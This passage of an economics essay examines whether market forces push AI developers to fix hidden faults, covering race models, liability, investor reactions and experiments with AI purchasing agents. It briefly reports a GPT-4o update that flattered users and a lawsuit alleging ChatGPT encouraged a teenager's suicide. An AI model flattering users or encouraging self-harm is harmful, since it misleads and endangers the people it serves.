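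Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose by it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose ten companies are racing for a prize worth $100 billion, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $60 billion. Each company's expected gain, in billions, is

0.8 × 100/10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

If one company drops out, the risk might fall to 19%, but that company would still bear its share of any catastrophe and could no longer win. Its expected loss would be 0.19 × $60 billion, or $11.4 billion, compared with $4 billion if it stays in, so it stays. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". If all ten stopped, each would avoid the $4 billion loss. With a constant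 risk of 20%, companies can expect to gain from the race if six take part, but not if seven do.

The critical number also matters for policy. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they can devote more resources to safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

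One of the three economists had earlier reached a different conclusion about extra competitors. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer chooses x, how much freedom to give its technology. A higher x makes the technology stronger, but the highest x that anyone chooses determines the risk for everyone. Developer i's payoff is

Uᵢ = (1 − F) × π × xᵢ^α / Σxⱼ^α − F

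Here F is the probability of catastrophe, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly a better technology improves the odds of winning. A developer who is more cautious than the most reckless one can catch up without adding to the risk, so all of them end up choosing the same x. If they all value winning equally, N developers can settle at an x below the maximum only if

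ε ≥ α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

where ε is the percentage by which a 1% increase in x would reduce the chance of survival. If π is 0.1 and α is 1, the right-hand side is 0.024 for two developers and 0.009 for ten. Ten developers therefore stop at a lower level of danger than two do, because a small improvement is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals.

The two models differ on whether a third or fourth company adds to the danger, and nobody has data that could settle the question. But in both, a single developer would be more careful than two rivals. This counts against the market objection where a catastrophe would hit everyone, though a monopoly on very powerful AI would bring dangers that neither model includes.

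### When companies would hold back

Firms that can watch each other and respond may do better. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model of two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

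In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ per year whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Let G be the yearly growth in profits if both firms race, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Both firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together if

λ > (1 − g) × G

For example, if G is 10% and g is one half, racing adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, so it is worth at most a 5% yearly risk of losing everything. Firms that care only about profit would therefore avoid large risks, which gives the market objection some support. But because they ignore the harm to anyone else, they would still prefer to race at a risk of 4% a year, which amounts to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years.

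Firms also find it harder to pace themselves if they can hide their progress. A firm that keeps its best model secret for a year can build a long lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about unreleased models would help.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In that model, a company suffers the same loss from a catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, so the loss cancels out when the company decides whether to deploy first. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't slow anyone down. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes largely from Tan's assumption that if a company waits, its rival will go ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh let the rival pause too.

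### How much competition might add to the risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the length and risk of a race among three companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule fixed the share of computing power each company spent on making AI more capable at the level best for all three jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

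The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is no evidence that a race would be this dangerous. It estimates how much caution competition would remove if it were. Let V be how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Under the common rule, companies accept the delay if V is at least r, their monthly discount rate. A racing company accepts it only if

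V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With Gan's values the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The much larger second term comes from the chance to take the prize from its rivals.

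If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. Competition would still account for most of the risk, but the desire to win would matter less, and each company's disregard for the danger it poses to others would matter more.

One careful company achieves much less. In the 75% case, if it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Even if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because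 the companies would race faster.

The model leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race, so it can't show how much customers' demands for reliable products would slow the race. It also leaves out the benefits the public would lose from a delay.

A common rule would require rivals to coordinate, which antitrust law normally discourages. The heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down in September 2026, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) says he thinks the executives are sincere, but he would rather see the leading companies stay roughly even in a competitive market. If the danger is small, Cowen's preference makes sense, since customers would get better products and no single company would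 dominate.

### Making companies pay through liability and insurance

A defender of markets can reply that the law can already make companies bear these costs. If people can sue for the harm an AI does to them, a company has to weigh that harm when it decides how careful to be. This works much like Pigou's charge, except that a court sets the amount after the harm occurs, when more is known about the damage.

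Liability gives a company enough reason to prevent harm only if the company could pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has an AI with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. Precautions that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would be worthwhile for society, but they would cost the company four times as much as they saved it.

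Victims must also be able to prove who harmed them. If they succeed in one case out of ten, the company pays for a tenth of the harm on average. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for this, but they would have to know how many cases never reached them. No victim could show which company's model was responsible for an effect such as a gradual decline in the quality of public debate.

Compulsory insurance can help with the first problem. An insurer that had to cover the whole $1 trillion would charge the company at least $10 billion a year, and far less if the company took the $2 billion precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists other things insurers can do, such as inspecting customers, refusing to cover careless ones and paying for safety research. But insurance also makes a company less careful, because someone else bears its losses. Insurers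 have sometimes priced risks too low to win business, or encouraged customers to meet formal requirements without reducing risk. Insurance reduces harm only if the precautions it brings about outweigh these effects.

Trout expects insurance to add little for small accidents and for faults that hurt a company's own customers, because market pressure already works there. It can add more for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where the market objection is weakest. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that insurance will do this without government action and suggests requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. A specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover, and no developer could use an insurer that it alone owned.

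No insurer could pay $1 trillion for one accident. American nuclear power companies have to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, but the total available is only about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that. Insurers are also wary of risks they have no record of, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

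After the worst catastrophes there might be no courts left to award damages. Tan argues that liability would still deter companies, because a company deploying an unsafe AI can't know in advance whether society would survive the resulting disaster. The fear of paying for a survivable disaster would make the company more careful about both kinds. This is a good argument if dangerous AI is likely to cause survivable disasters before unsurvivable ones, or at least as often. It doesn't help with the slow decline that Christiano described, which might never produce an accident that anyone could sue over.

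## Whether investors and managers respond to hidden harm

The market objection's sixth premise is that owners and managers respond to an actual or expected loss of business by fixing the fault. But a company can expect to pay for a harm eventually and still decide to carry on. Investors could in principle make managers fix the fault long before customers leave. If investors expect a hidden fault to cost the company money, they will sell its shares, and managers usually own enough shares to care about the share price.

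### Measuring a lost reputation

Economists measure how investors react to misconduct with an event study, which compares a company's share price around the day of some news with what the price would probably have done otherwise. The abnormal return is

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose a bank's shares fall by 3% on the day a regulator fines it, while the market falls by 1%. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the shares should have fallen by 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. If the fine equals 0.3% of the bank's market value, the remaining 1.5% is a reputational loss. It reflects investors' belief that customers, lenders or suppliers will now offer the bank worse terms.

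In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) applied this method to 40 British cases from 2001 to 2011. At the time, British regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and shareholders hardly ever sued. One announcement therefore contained nearly all the news, whereas in the United States the news often comes out over several years.

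| | Firm wronged customers or investors | Firm wronged outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of market value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

The firms that wronged customers included some that sold them unsuitable mortgage investments, and those that wronged outsiders included banks with poor checks against money laundering. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the margin of error allows for a real loss of about 2%. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the pattern held when Armour and colleagues added cases in which the news had leaked early.

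Research on American polluters supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violations reduced share values, but by about as much as the legal penalties cost. A summary by the asset manager Mirova reports that the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and that the first news of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. When cases that became public only at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss was reputational, too little to distinguish from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty. Legal penalties had grown, but more slowly than the companies' market values.

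When a company deceives its investors, the damage to its reputation can cost it far more than the fine. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that, for companies that had misstated their accounts, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

This pattern can arise even when investors and customers aren't callous. A customer whom a bank has cheated will expect it to cheat her again, but she learns little about how it will treat her from reading that it failed to stop a money launderer. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. By the same reasoning, investors would punish an AI company more readily for giving its own customers bad advice than for selling software that raises other people's rents.

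### Whether share prices foresee a harm

Event studies measure how share prices react to news, so they can't show how investors treat a harm that nobody has announced. Such a harm might be missing from the share price because investors haven't noticed it, or because it will never cost the company anything. In the second case the price is accurate, and better-informed investors would not change it.

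Investors can be slow to notice what affects a company's profits. Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, followed the companies on a published list of the 100 best American employers. From 1984 to 2009, their shares returned 3.5% a year more than standard risk factors would predict and 2.1% more than industry benchmarks. The companies also tended to report better profits than analysts had expected, so investors seem to have undervalued satisfied employees until the profits arrived. In a 2009 draft, Edmans found the excess returns were even more significant from 1998 to 2005, although Fortune magazine was publicizing the list.

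If investors take years to price in a benefit that a magazine publicizes, they may well take longer to price in a harm that a company hides. The comparison is inexact because short sellers profit when a share price falls, which gives them a reason to look for bad news.

Investors had known about tobacco's harm for decades. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) studied American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies from 1965 to 2006. Shares in these companies returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than those of comparable companies, or roughly 3% a year. Pension funds, universities and similar institutions held fewer of these shares, probably because owning them would have been embarrassing. This kept the price down, which raised the return for those who did buy. Suppose a company's dividend grows by 4% a year. Buyers who want a 12% return will pay 12.5 times next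 year's dividend, but buyers who want 14% will pay only 10 times. Hong and Kacperczyk estimate that, relative to measures such as profits, the shares sold for 15% to 20% less than those of similar companies.

Fear of lawsuits could explain part of the extra return, and tobacco companies may have done better in court than investors expected. But the other companies still outperformed by about 2.5% a year.

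Investors had reacted to the harm while the evidence was still building. From 1947 to 1965, tobacco shares lagged the market by about 3% a year, though Hong and Kacperczyk caution that other things changed over such a long period. Investors' disapproval didn't stop the companies from selling cigarettes. A low share price hurts a company most when it needs to sell new shares, and cigarette makers could fund themselves from profits. AI developers are more exposed because they have raised enormous sums from outside investors to pay for computing power.

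### A liability twenty-five years away

Even investors who foresee a harm perfectly may want the company to go ahead. Suppose an AI company learns that its product is doing damage for which a court could make it pay $10 billion in 25 years. At a discount rate of 8%, the payment is worth

$10 billion / 1.08²⁵ = $1.46 billion

today, because that sum would grow to $10 billion if the company invested it at 8%. Suppose also that preventing the damage would cost $40 million a year, which is worth $427 million today. A company that was certain to pay would prevent the damage. But if there were only a one-in-four chance that victims could prove their case, the expected liability would be $365 million, and shareholders would do better if the company did nothing.

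The managers can ignore the harm and still serve their shareholders faithfully only because the $10 billion payment is both delayed and uncertain. With no discounting, a one-in-four chance of paying it would cost $2.5 billion on average, more than the $1 billion cost of prevention.

The chemical company DuPont made a decision much like this in 1984. It had found PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, in drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from internal documents. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, for a total of $18.8 million in 1984 terms. By a deliberately low estimate, the damage to local people's health came to $369 million on the same basis. DuPont didn't build the incinerator, and it doubled production.

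DuPont's legal costs came to about $1.1 billion, but nearly all of this arose in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, it was worth only about $100 million when the executives met. The incinerator would have paid for itself only if the chance of being caught was more than about 19%. Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance must have looked smaller, since the case against DuPont depended on several unlikely events, including a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies taking the other side. By the time the story broke, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped the attention of the press.

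It's impossible to tell from one company how common such decisions are, and nobody knows what odds the executives assumed. Interest rates were also unusually high. At a 4% rate, the same payments would have been worth about $390 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have looked like a much better investment.

Heavier penalties might not have solved the problem either, because a company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit by not looking for evidence of harm. When DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI company could be similarly reluctant to search years of conversation logs for harm.

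### Why managers favour what investors can see

Managers may also neglect a fault even when fixing it would benefit shareholders. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this can happen even when investors aren't fooled.

Suppose that any company in an industry can add $2 million to this year's profit by skipping maintenance, which will cost it $3 million next year. Investors see the profit but not the maintenance. They assume that every company skips it, so when a company reports $10 million, they correctly treat only $8 million as genuine. A manager who did the maintenance would report $8 million, and investors would credit the company with only $6 million. Managers who care about the current share price therefore all skip the maintenance, and each company wastes about $1 million. Companies could skip checking an AI's answers for subtle errors for the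 same reason if investors couldn't tell which companies did it. An auditor who reported how much each company spent on checking would help.

Pay can distort effort inside a company too. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for easily measured tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

In a simple version, an engineer spends x hours a week on features that bring users back, which her employer can measure, and y hours looking for subtle errors, which it can't. She chooses the hours that maximize

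30(x + y) + bx − (x² + y²)/2 − xy/2

The first term is her own satisfaction from the work, and b is her bonus for each hour of measured work. The other terms are fatigue, including the way that each task leaves her with less energy for the other. Her best choice satisfies

x + y/2 = 30 + b and y + x/2 = 30

The table shows the result if an hour of looking for errors is worth three times as much to the company as an hour on features. Value to the company is measured in feature hours, before subtracting the cost of the bonus.

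| Bonus (b) | Hours on features | Hours looking for errors | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The largest bonus makes her work 60 hours instead of 40, yet the company gets less. If the two kinds of work were equally valuable, the bonus would have raised the total from 40 to 60. With these numbers, the bonus harms the company only if an hour of looking for errors is worth more than twice an hour on features. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a firm may do best to pay a flat salary even when it could measure part of the job well.

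### Evidence for and against short-termism

Many executives admit to the behaviour that Stein described. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American financial executives for a 2005 paper. Roughly 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half would delay a new project even if the company lost some value as a result. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented?* also cites survey evidence that firms demand higher returns from new investments than their cost of capital justifies.

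Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen studied what companies did in years when their chief executives' shares vested and could be sold. Boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the timing was unlikely to depend on whether the company currently had good projects. When more shares were about to vest, spending on research and equipment grew more slowly, and companies were more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a narrow margin. This is good evidence that managers sometimes sacrifice investment for the current share price, but it doesn't show how much the economy loses.

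The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism does much harm. He pointed out in 2017 that critics had been warning about it since around 1980. If they had been right, American companies should have been in serious trouble by then, but profits were close to record levels. Investors have also invested heavily in young companies that may not make a profit for years, including AI developers. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that impatient shareholders need not cause a problem, because a good long-term investment can raise the share price today, which benefits even someone who plans to sell next month. But the price rises only if investors can recognize a good investment when the company makes it, and in Stein's model they cannot.

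Kaplan's evidence is much less reassuring about harm to outsiders, since a company that gets away with such harm makes higher profits. The legal scholar Mark Roe, another sceptic about short-termism, argues that companies damage the environment mainly because the harm falls on other people. If Roe is right, more patient shareholders wouldn't have made DuPont's neighbours much safer.

### Who controls AI companies and what they report

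Fewer people can profit by uncovering faults at a private company than at a public one, because a private company has no daily share price and outsiders can't easily bet that its value will fall. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses with privately raised money. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, so investors can sell their shares or bet against them. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

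Shareholders who dislike what Meta does can sell, but they can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, together control a majority of its votes. Founders with this control can resist pressure for quick profits, which might help with faults that take years to appear, but they can also ignore investors worried about those faults.

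OpenAI and Anthropic have given some power to people who are supposed to put the company's mission first. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. Such power can be difficult to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have sincerely thought the dismissal was a mistake, and the board gave them little evidence to support it.

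AI companies mostly report usage and revenue to investors. Alphabet has reported the Gemini app's monthly users and how many tokens its models process. Meta has reported daily users and said that better AI recommendations increased the time people spent on its apps. OpenAI publicizes its weekly users and revenue. These figures might not fall if an assistant gave worse advice in ways users didn't notice. Renewals by business customers who test the product carefully would be more informative.

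Aghion and Stein (2008) applied Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning to the choice between growth and profit margins. Managers have limited time, and whether investors emphasize growth or margins can affect how managers divide it. Investors who reward AI companies for user growth could similarly draw effort away from accuracy. OpenAI set a target for daily users during its "Code Orange", which is consistent with this, but investors may not have asked for the target.

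Investors have reacted sharply to some visible mistakes. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a false statement about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion, or nearly 8%, of its market value in a day. Investors were probably worried more about Google falling behind Microsoft, which had just announced a version of its search engine that used OpenAI's technology, than about the error itself.

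Documented harm to users has had no obvious effect on OpenAI's value. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025. In April it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In October employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Revenue was growing fast, so the higher valuation doesn't prove that investors ignored the harm. A markdown of 2.3%, the average reputational loss for British firms that wronged customers or investors, would have been less than $12 billion, which is too small to detect within a $200 billion rise.

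## Whether AI purchasing agents would help customers

Customers may soon have help from purchasing agents, which are AI systems that search, compare, negotiate or buy on behalf of a person or firm. An agent could read the terms that people skip, work out what a product will really cost, and do the paperwork of switching to a better supplier. If such agents worked well, the market objection would be much stronger, because customers could detect faults they now miss and leave companies they now put up with.

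### Cheaper search, bargaining and switching

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking that both sides keep to them. Someone with a broken boiler might phone two plumbers, while an agent could ask fifty for quotes, read all their reviews and follow the job until it was finished. Because its time costs very little, an agent could also bargain with many owners at once over a summer rental, starting more than a year ahead. A family that buys a house once a decade could use an agent that draws on millions of earlier sales.

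AI purchasing agents should help customers most where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call. In the earlier hotel example, the hotel profited from hiding the parking charge only while more than a fifth of guests overlooked it. If most guests booked through agents that added up the full price, hotels would earn more by revealing the charge.

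Cheaper switching would also help customers. In an earlier example, a provider could keep a customer despite neglect that cost her £30, because switching would have taken £30 worth of her time. If an agent could move her account for £3, the provider could keep her only if its neglect cost her no more than £3.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether customers will end up better off. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Firms may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. Agents can also harm other people. For example, if job applicants use AI to flood employers with tailored letters, employers may find it harder to pick the right candidate.

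### Who owns the agent

Whether a purchasing agent helps customers depends largely on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the customer takes from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the shop lends to its visitors. A shop's agent is convenient and may know the shop's products better. But it may steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most, ignore better offers elsewhere and make it harder to leave. Rothschild agrees in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that such agents serve the business rather than the consumer.

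A customer's own agent may not always act in the customer's interest either. Some agents may be free and carry advertising, or come bundled with phones and delivery services, so their providers would have to satisfy someone besides the shopper.

Shops can also try to block outside agents, as Amazon has done in court. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned it on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court ruled the assistant is a tool, so the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon therefore couldn't use computer-crime laws against Perplexity. *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes the court's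 view that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and taken Perplexity back to court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

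Amazon meanwhile sends its own agent to other companies' shops. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, report that tens of millions of outside products are eligible for its Buy for Me service, which completes the purchase once the customer has confirmed the order. They also cite Adobe figures showing that traffic from AI tools to American shopping sites rose almost eightfold in the year to the 2025 holiday season, though from a low base. Amazon may have good reasons to keep out software it can't check, since it has to deal with mistaken orders. But if large shops admit only their own agents, customers who want an agent to shop there will have to use the shop's, whether they trust it or not.

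### How agents shop

Even an AI agent that works only for the customer can choose products badly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose things such as toothpaste and office lamps for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

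The models sensibly preferred products that were cheaper and better rated, and were less likely to choose those labelled as sponsored. But their choices also depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner an estimated 4.5% of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. With Claude or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%.

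The models also bought different things. Claude chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25%. When Google updated Gemini, it switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row. A customer's purchases could therefore change overnight even though she still wanted the same things.

Sellers can take advantage of these quirks. Allouah and colleagues gave another AI the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewriting had no measurable effect in three-quarters of cases, but in the rest it produced large gains, including 23.6 percentage points of market share for an unchanged iPhone cover.

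In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) put AI agents on both sides of a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for restaurants with particular dishes and amenities such as outdoor seating, and restaurants' agents made them offers. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When the agents searched for themselves, the leading models still did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing its amenities.

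However, all the models were strongly biased towards the first offer they received, which made speed 10 to 30 times as advantageous to restaurants as quality. Agents also made worse decisions when they saw 100 search results instead of three, which reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. This counts against the argument that purchasing agents would help customers, which relies on agents comparing far more options than people do.

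Both experiments used models from 2025. In the mock shop, newer models made fewer simple mistakes than older ones, so current agents may do better. People also favour products at the top of a page, and neither experiment measured how well human shoppers would have done. Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with an almost all-knowing shopper instead of with what the customer could have achieved alone.

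### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without human help. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

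Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people. In two of them, each agent had an even chance of using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

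The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people had seen both sets of results, which a real customer usually wouldn't. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its prices, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

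The participants were volunteers from one company who traded mostly cheap items, and people may take more care over something expensive, such as a house. But if customers can't tell that their agent is bargaining badly, they have no reason to switch to a better one.

### When shops and sellers learn the agent's habits

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, models a shop and its sellers that all profit from an agent's biases without ever making an agreement. The shop decides how far to rank products by quality and how far by what sellers pay. Sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. They all try different strategies and repeat the ones that earn most. The agent gives each product a score of

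U = αq − βp + B

where q is the product's quality, p is its price, α and β are the weights on them, and B is the effect of biases such as favouring the top of the list. The higher the score, the more likely the agent is to buy the product.

When only the shop learned to exploit the biases, customers' benefit fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the shop still ranked products by quality and better sellers could afford to spend more on descriptions. These effects add up to a loss of about 17%, but when everyone learned, the loss was 37%. The shop was now giving its top places to high bidders, and tailored descriptions worked best there. Competition law would be hard to apply to this, because it generally requires evidence of coordination.

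The size of the loss depends heavily on the agent's bias. With Affonso's numbers, quality and price together give the best product a score only 0.054 higher than the worst product's, while being listed first adds 1.3. Prices and ratings influenced the real models in the mock shop much more. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from shop and sellers learning together fell by about half, and it almost disappeared when the agent had no biases. Customers in the simulation also never leave the shop, however badly they do.

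Even an agent with no biases can leave customers worse off if sellers change their prices. In Guo and colleagues' model, a shopping site sells two of three products. Without AI, people compare only those two and give too much weight to the feature that stands out, which is price. An agent considers all three products and chooses the best one for each customer.

Suppose the products have quality scores of 100, 80 and 50 and cost nothing to make. A point of quality is worth between $0 and $2 to each customer, with all values equally common, and people without AI give quality half the weight it deserves. The table applies the model's formulas to these invented numbers. The benefit is what the product is worth to the customer minus its price.

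| Products on the site | Best product's price without AI | Best product's price with an agent | Average benefit without AI | Average benefit with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | $12.50 | $23.81 | $87.50 | $79.72 |
| Best and worst | $28.57 | $23.81 | $71.43 | $79.72 |

On the site with the best and middle products, people had focused too much on price, which forced the sellers to compete hard. An agent gives full weight to the better product's quality, so that product's maker can charge more. The middle product's price also rises, from $5.00 to $7.62. At unchanged prices, better choices between the two products would have raised the average benefit by about 80 cents. On the site with the best and worst products, the agent introduces a close competitor to both, so prices fall and customers gain.

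Agents may also reveal how much each customer is willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary customers with spending limits between $50 and $500. Another AI read the agent's conversation with the seller and guessed the limit. The guess rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the true limit when the agent had only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies often, but by only $21 when it had a secret dollar limit and no description. The agent with the description revealed the customer's limit by shopping as that sort of person would. The experiment measured only the guesses, so it doesn't show how much more real sellers would charge.

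### Who judges the agent

A purchasing agent is itself an AI service, so its owner has to judge whether it is serving her well. If she gets a second agent to check the first, she then has to judge the second one.

This regress matters little for some purchases. A customer can look up the price of the headphones her agent bought and see whether it overpaid. But she can't easily check its choice of pension adviser, because she can't judge pension advice herself. If the agent and the adviser run on the same AI model, the agent may also approve bad advice because it would have made the same mistake. More agents help only if someone can eventually check their work against something other than another agent's opinion.

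Independent testers can detect some biases without knowing which product is best. If an agent changes its choice when the tester shuffles the products on the page, position is influencing it. Allouah and colleagues propose publishing profiles of how each agent responds to position, price, ratings and badges. A provider could then reduce a position bias by shuffling the products several times and combining the agent's choices, and could advertise the improvement, as defenders of market correction would expect. However, testers would have to repeat the work after every update, and providers might train their agents to do well on the published tests. Testing an agent's choice of pension advisers would be much harder, because the testers would need to know which advisers were good.

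The law could also impose a duty of loyalty on agents' providers, like a lawyer's duty to put the client first. A provider under this duty couldn't take secret commissions from sellers, and investigators could look for such payments even if no customer had noticed bad advice. Affonso suggests going further by barring companies that run a marketplace and rank its products from also controlling the agents that shop there. But a loyal agent can still be incompetent. Haiku got worse prices without being disloyal to the people it represented, and the agent in Guo and colleagues' model is perfectly loyal.

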